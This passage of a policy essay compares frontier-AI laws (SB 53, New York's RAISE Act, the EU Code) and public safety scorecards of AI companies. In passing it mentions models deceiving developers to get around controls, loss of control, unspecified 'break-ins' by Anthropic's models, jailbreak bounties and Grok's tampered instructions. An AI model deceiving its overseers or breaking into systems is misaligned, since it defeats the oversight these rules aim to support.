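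New York originally planned a harsher law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and adopted California's revenue test for which developers count as large.

Smaller developers that train a model above the size limit have lighter duties. They must report incidents, avoid false statements and publish a short report with each model, covering basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. In both states, the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

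### What the public sees

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it releases a new model. The law therefore forbids a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least for a model large enough to be covered. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

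The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. California requires companies to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests. New York's rule is similar, except that its new office must agree to any different schedule. The laws therefore cover METR's worry about dangers that arise before release, but only officials receive the information.

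The EU leans further towards private reporting. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories send their full framework and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They also keep technical documentation for at least ten years and provide it on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

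The AI Office comes much closer than either state agency to the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability. It can question a company, run its own evaluations of a model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to reject a weak framework.

### Incidents that don't count

Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The broadest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

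By this definition, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the break-ins by its models, or the eleven months in which its biological weapons filters did not screen contractors' chats. Neither is known to have hurt anyone. The public learned about both because Anthropic chose to disclose them. The EU Code is stricter here, since a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, is reportable within five days even if no one is injured.

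California's 15 days also start when the company discovers an incident, so a company that overlooks one for seven months can still meet the deadline. In both states, a company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Otherwise, the public will have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, officials may struggle to include much detail in the summaries without identifying the company.

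### How SB 53 makes a voluntary text binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own rules and follow them, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be.

1. The company writes a framework that covers ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its internal use of models.
2. It publishes the framework and must comply with it.
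3. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework.
5. If it breaks any of these rules, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

If a company promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test before staff use any new model widely, skipping the test for one model is now a violation. Before 2026, the company would have faced embarrassment at most. If it also knowingly makes the false claim to reporters that it followed its framework, that is a second violation, and the two together could cost it $2 million.

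The justification rule partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies reword their frameworks without explaining why. But a company can still change its framework up to a month before publishing the change, and the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

SB 53 does not require a company's framework to be demanding. A company must run monthly tests if its framework promises them, but it can hardly violate a framework that says only that it "may" run tests. The law therefore gives companies a new reason to be vague. Lawyers reviewing drafts will probably ask for words like "may", though some companies might resist because customers, employees and journalists also read these documents.

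SB 53 makes it somewhat easier to find out about a broken promise. A company must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years, so the attorney general could later compare it with the published version. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report violations to the attorney general or federal authorities. This protection is for the company's own employees, so it probably wouldn't help an embedded evaluator who works for METR. New York's act has no equivalent.

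### Roadmaps and dated goals

SB 53 mostly doesn't cover a roadmap that a company publishes separately from its "frontier AI framework". The law requires the company to comply with that framework, which it defines as the company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A goal of finishing a project by next July is a plan rather than a protocol, so a company that misses it hasn't violated its framework.

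A company can also choose which document it uses to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The roadmap belongs to the voluntary policy, so it is outside the text that California can enforce.

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to comply. It covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, wherever the statement appears. If Anthropic announced that it had met its jailbreak goal when it knew its system had lost to the bounty hunters, the attorney general could sue over the false statement, but not over the missed goal.

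Even that protection is limited, because the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The claim "broadly achieved" would be very hard to prove false. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress would probably be exempt, because many of the researchers who saw the evidence leaned toward the same conclusion.

None of the three laws requires dated safety goals. The EU Code comes closest by asking each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached, and to describe the safeguards it would need at each level. A company that expected to reach the next level in mid-2027 would in effect have told the AI Office when its safeguards must be ready. But this is a forecast of when risk will increase, which the company can revise, and the public may see only a summary.

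New York could go further without a new statute because its act lets the office that administers it consider additional publication requirements, which could arguably include a list of safety goals with dates. In California, a developer could voluntarily put a dated goal in the framework the law requires, and would then have to meet the goal or publicly justify changing it. Given the penalties, companies have little reason to do this unless someone asks them to.

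### Penalties and enforcement

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 per cent, whereas the EU's 3 per cent would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company that markets itself on safety. But the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain more than $1 million from an early release.

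New York can't have penalised anyone yet, but California could have sued at any time since January. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the EU's rules became enforceable for new models in 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in 2027. We have not checked whether California or the EU has brought a case.

### When investors read the safety statements

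Anthropic may face more legal risk from its shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements, including statements about safety. Its shares now trade publicly, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they rose when the company announced its November delays.

Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading claim in its registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This rule applies to Anthropic's statement, shortly before the offering, that it had met its AI-research threshold.

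The potential damages are far larger than SB 53's fines. Suppose a company sold 100 million shares at $83 each, and the price fell to $73 when investors learned that it had misdescribed its safeguards. Those investors would lose $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

After the offering, investors can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, such as in a risk report or on a roadmap page, but they have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their losses. The law protects many forecasts that carry suitable warnings, and a goal for July 2027 would usually count as a forecast. A false claim to have completed a goal is much riskier for the company because it is a statement about the past.

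Investors' interests only partly overlap with the public's. Shareholders lose money when the share price falls, but a serious weakness in biological safeguards might never affect it. SB 53, by contrast, expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

The threat of lawsuits may also make voluntary reports less useful. A cautious lawyer might now advise Anthropic to leave out details like the unfinished red-teaming in its roadmap entries, or to surround them with so many warnings that readers miss them. But leaving them out also carries some legal risk, because it can mislead investors if the rest of the entry sounds like a complete success.

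### Anthropic's June proposal

Safety advocates had settled for transparency laws partly because they couldn't get more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls how hard it was to persuade policymakers to act while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. By June 2026 his company, Anthropic, thought the situation had changed. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises its Advanced AI Framework, argues that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient".

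Under that proposal, large developers would have to publish regular risk reports as well as frameworks and system cards. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk reports and the company's tests. A government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The proposal would legally require much of what Anthropic now reports voluntarily, but not its roadmap.

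The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasted this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. It found that most of what OpenAI's plan needed to work did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. It also dated Anthropic's framework to June or earlier, so the company met its roadmap deadline of 1 July, although it announced this a week late.

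### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would also cover training and internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- compulsory tests by a government agency or licensed outside testers, which could stop a model's release or its training inside the company
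- embedded evaluators with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security

Unlike the roadmap, the last principle would make further progress on capabilities depend on progress on safety. It would need a good way to measure "matching gains", and Anthropic's earlier thresholds failed because of this kind of problem.

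Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei wants the legal wait to be 60 to 90 days. The company has also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

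These steps, along with the delayed training run and the pause in releases, required sacrifices from Anthropic, which makes them more convincing than another statement of principle. But Amodei calls them experiments, and outsiders can't see when a training run ends or what staff do with the model in the two weeks that follow. METR's team inside the company could check. Anthropic could also write the two-week wait into its Frontier Compliance Framework, and California could then enforce it.

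More detail may come in January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's planned framework will treat the speed of research separately from safeguards on particular models. Amodei has already outlined such a policy, so the framework will add most if it defines when a model is "significantly more capable" and who decides this.

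Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

### The federal bills

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, and vary with the size of the developer. Compulsory audits would be an advance on SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it uses third parties but doesn't require it to hire one.

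Senators have discussed a stronger approach. A September draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care, and would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Who would lose from these rules

Supporters of a national law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the House bill would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill that followed would set uniform national standards, and the Senate draft would also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave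 Californians with less information than they get now.

The case for uniform rules is weaker than it sounds for California and New York, because New York has already copied California's main requirements and a company could meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The case would be stronger if many states adopted different rules.

Anthropic has become less willing to let federal law override state law. In June it would have accepted an override if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. By November, Amodei thought any federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, leaving states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

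Publishing documents costs a large company little, and SB 53 lets it use its existing system cards. New York will also charge large developers to run its new office, but each company that pays will have more than $500 million in revenue. Proposals that would delay research would be a greater burden. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and puts the US lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual loss of lead time would be smaller because the wait would restrict only one use of a model, but the loss would recur with each major advance.

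*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company may favour rules that it already meets and smaller rivals would find expensive.

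The strongest reply to Karpf's worry is that Anthropic has asked for a regulator that could block its own models, which a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to do. The worry applies better to SB 53. California's legislature noted that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, then required large developers to write them. This quickly produced a law that companies could follow, but each company still decides what to promise in its own framework.

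## Scorecards that compare companies' disclosures

Each company writes its own safety framework, so comparing their promises means reading documents that differ in length, scope and vocabulary. Several organisations now make these comparisons for the public and summarise them as grades, percentages or ratings, which are quick to read and easy for journalists to quote.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

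The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the categories they knew best.

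| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
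| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other three categories are risk assessment, current harms, and governance.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. It now has 2.28, just under the 2.3 that a C+ requires, and the new index lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers agreed. Other reasonable weightings might erase the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but probably not the one between Anthropic and Mistral.

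The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the comparison doesn't establish that the other companies were copying Anthropic.

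Anthropic gave up its stricter promise between the two editions, but its overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers may have credited other parts of the new policy, such as outside reviews of risk reports, and the addition of a panel member may also have affected the grade. Someone who read only the letter grades would conclude that Anthropic's framework had improved and would miss the change that worried the reviewers most.

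The index also partly measures agreement with the institute. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could be open about its work and still reasonably decline to sign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These two indicators probably have little effect on the grades, since they are two of ten in one of six categories.

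### How the White House study scored silence

An earlier study relied less on experts' overall impressions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments that companies first made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

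The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple had the lowest, 13 per cent. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company earned a point only if the researchers found a public document showing that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if its documents had too little detail or it had published none. A zero could therefore mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected, or that it protects them well but doesn't disclose this. If every missing point reflects a lack of disclosure, the companies' real performance on weight security could be anywhere between 17 and 100 per cent. Even the 17 per cent assumes that the companies described themselves truthfully.

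The researchers were much more generous when a commitment didn't apply. They gave companies that made no audio or image models all four points for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Four points is 13 per cent of the total, the same as Apple's entire score. These full marks partly explain why watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92 per cent.

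Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. They defend their method because the companies made their commitments in public, spoke in favour of transparency, and control their own scores by choosing what to disclose. Companies can reasonably withhold some information about model weights for security. But for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have published something similar without making their weights easier to steal.

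### Asking every company the same questions

Comparison should be easier when companies all answer the same questionnaire. The OECD runs a voluntary one for the G7 countries, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, and publishes the answers. Its 39 questions cover subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of the nine companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had submitted a report. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, and the other three are Chinese companies based outside the G7.

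The organisations answered the same questions, but their answers were not comparable. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. Most did not clearly separate the measures they had in place from those they were planning or piloting, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked.

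Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and linked to documents they had already published. A company can later edit or delete a linked page, which makes it harder to compare answers from year to year.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework, with more structured questions and separate tracks for companies that develop models and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Anthropic and Google were not on the launch list, though they could still take part. The new format may make companies' answers comparable, but those answers will probably still be unverified. According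 to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations vouch for the accuracy of their own answers.

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what companies disclose about the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, websites and other documents from or about 13 organisations. Smith (2026) lists the organisations in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, and they include most of the large developers, but not xAI. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are.

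The Partnership on AI's headline ratings compare a group of leaders with the rest of the field. On reporting incidents and policy violations, for example, the leaders made "moderate" progress and the rest "limited" progress. These ratings help policymakers see where the gaps are, but they put little pressure on any single company. The partnership also warns that companies increasingly give information to officials in private under recent laws and voluntary commitments. SB 53's summaries of internal risks are shared this way, so public scorecards cannot grade them.

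### Who else publishes dated safety goals

None of the institute's 37 indicators or the White House study's 30 measures whether a company sets safety goals with dates. Readers therefore can't tell from the two scorecards whether Google DeepMind, xAI or Microsoft has anything like Anthropic's roadmap.

OpenAI's two dated targets are for automating research. Its chief scientist presented them alongside a safety plan, which The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes as a five-layer model, ranging from the AI's own values to the safety of the whole system around it.

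Meta promises in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to review that document at least once a year, but this deadline doesn't require Meta to make anything safer. Meta has also committed to publishing a specification of how its models should behave, but the Future of Life Institute had found none by June. The passage the institute quotes gives no date for this commitment, so readers of its index can't tell whether Meta is late.

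A scorecard could easily add a line for dated goals, giving the number that fell due in the past year and how many the company met, moved or dropped. Anthropic's archive already contains most of the dates. Someone outside the company would need to judge how difficult the goals were, or a company could get a perfect record by setting easy ones. The scorecard should also show when a company has set no goals, because otherwise that company would appear never to have failed.

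### Disclosure, safety and candour

All of these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and a company can publish a lot without being safe. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. For instance, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

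Scores may also discourage honesty. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations that took part in the G7 framework strongly object to anyone ranking their reports, because a ranking could penalise honest answers and deter others from taking part.

In the summer index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished "after some period of broad internal use". The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. That is good advice, but other companies may do the same or worse, and they avoided the criticism by not mentioning the subject. Even so, OpenAI led the risk assessment category, and reviewers praised Alibaba for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

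The White House study, by contrast, neither rewarded nor penalised candour. A company that admitted it had no programme for detecting insider threats would get zero, the same as a company that never mentioned one.

Scorers have a good reply to both complaints: they can't credit work they have no evidence of. If they did, every company could claim excellent safeguards that it was unable to discuss. This reply is convincing when scorers are judging whether a company has kept a public promise, because a company that wanted credit for making the promise should be willing to show how it kept it. The reply is much less convincing when readers treat the score as a ranking of safety. A better scorecard would separate what a company has shown it does, what it admits it doesn't do, and what outsiders don't know, and it would rate companies higher for admitting they don't do something than for saying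 nothing about it.

Outsiders can test some safeguards themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks several companies' models by how much it costs to break their defences when they are attacked under the same conditions. Outsiders can't test internal monitoring or the security of model weights this way, so for those they still depend on disclosure or on evaluators with inside access.

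Mistral made a more specific complaint to Axios, saying that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is partly fair, because there are safeguards that a developer can't control after release. But a company that releases a model's weights can also publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do in Seoul and, according to the institute, has not done. Other open developers document their work thoroughly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies out of 100 for transparency about how they build and distribute their models. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose flagship models are open, averaged 81, while Mistral was in a bottom group of three that averaged 15.

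### Have scores changed what companies do?

The same transparency index provides the best evidence that a score can change a company's conduct. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in 2023. For the next edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and every company they had scored before published something new. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose to 58. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so they probably would not have released all of this information without it.

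In 2025 the average score fell to about 40. The researchers had changed the indicators, which makes the two years hard to compare, but some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic was among six companies whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. The five largest US developers they scored, including Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

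Public embarrassment also led xAI to publish the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok. In 2025, unauthorised changes to those instructions had led Grok first to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. xAI promised to keep the published instructions up to date, but when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025.

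The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and noted that more than half of them now answer it. He could be right, but he has an interest in thinking so, and answering a survey is a small step for a company. Participation can also fall. xAI failed to respond this summer for the first time since the first edition.

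Both the transparency index and the xAI case involve companies publishing more, which is easier than giving up a release or a training run. The evidence that scorecards work is weaker for harder promises, because the four companies that loosened their pledges to pause have all had their safety practices graded in public. The summer index's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse this change. Anthropic's current policy does not restore the old pledge, and no evidence connects its November pause in releases to its grade.
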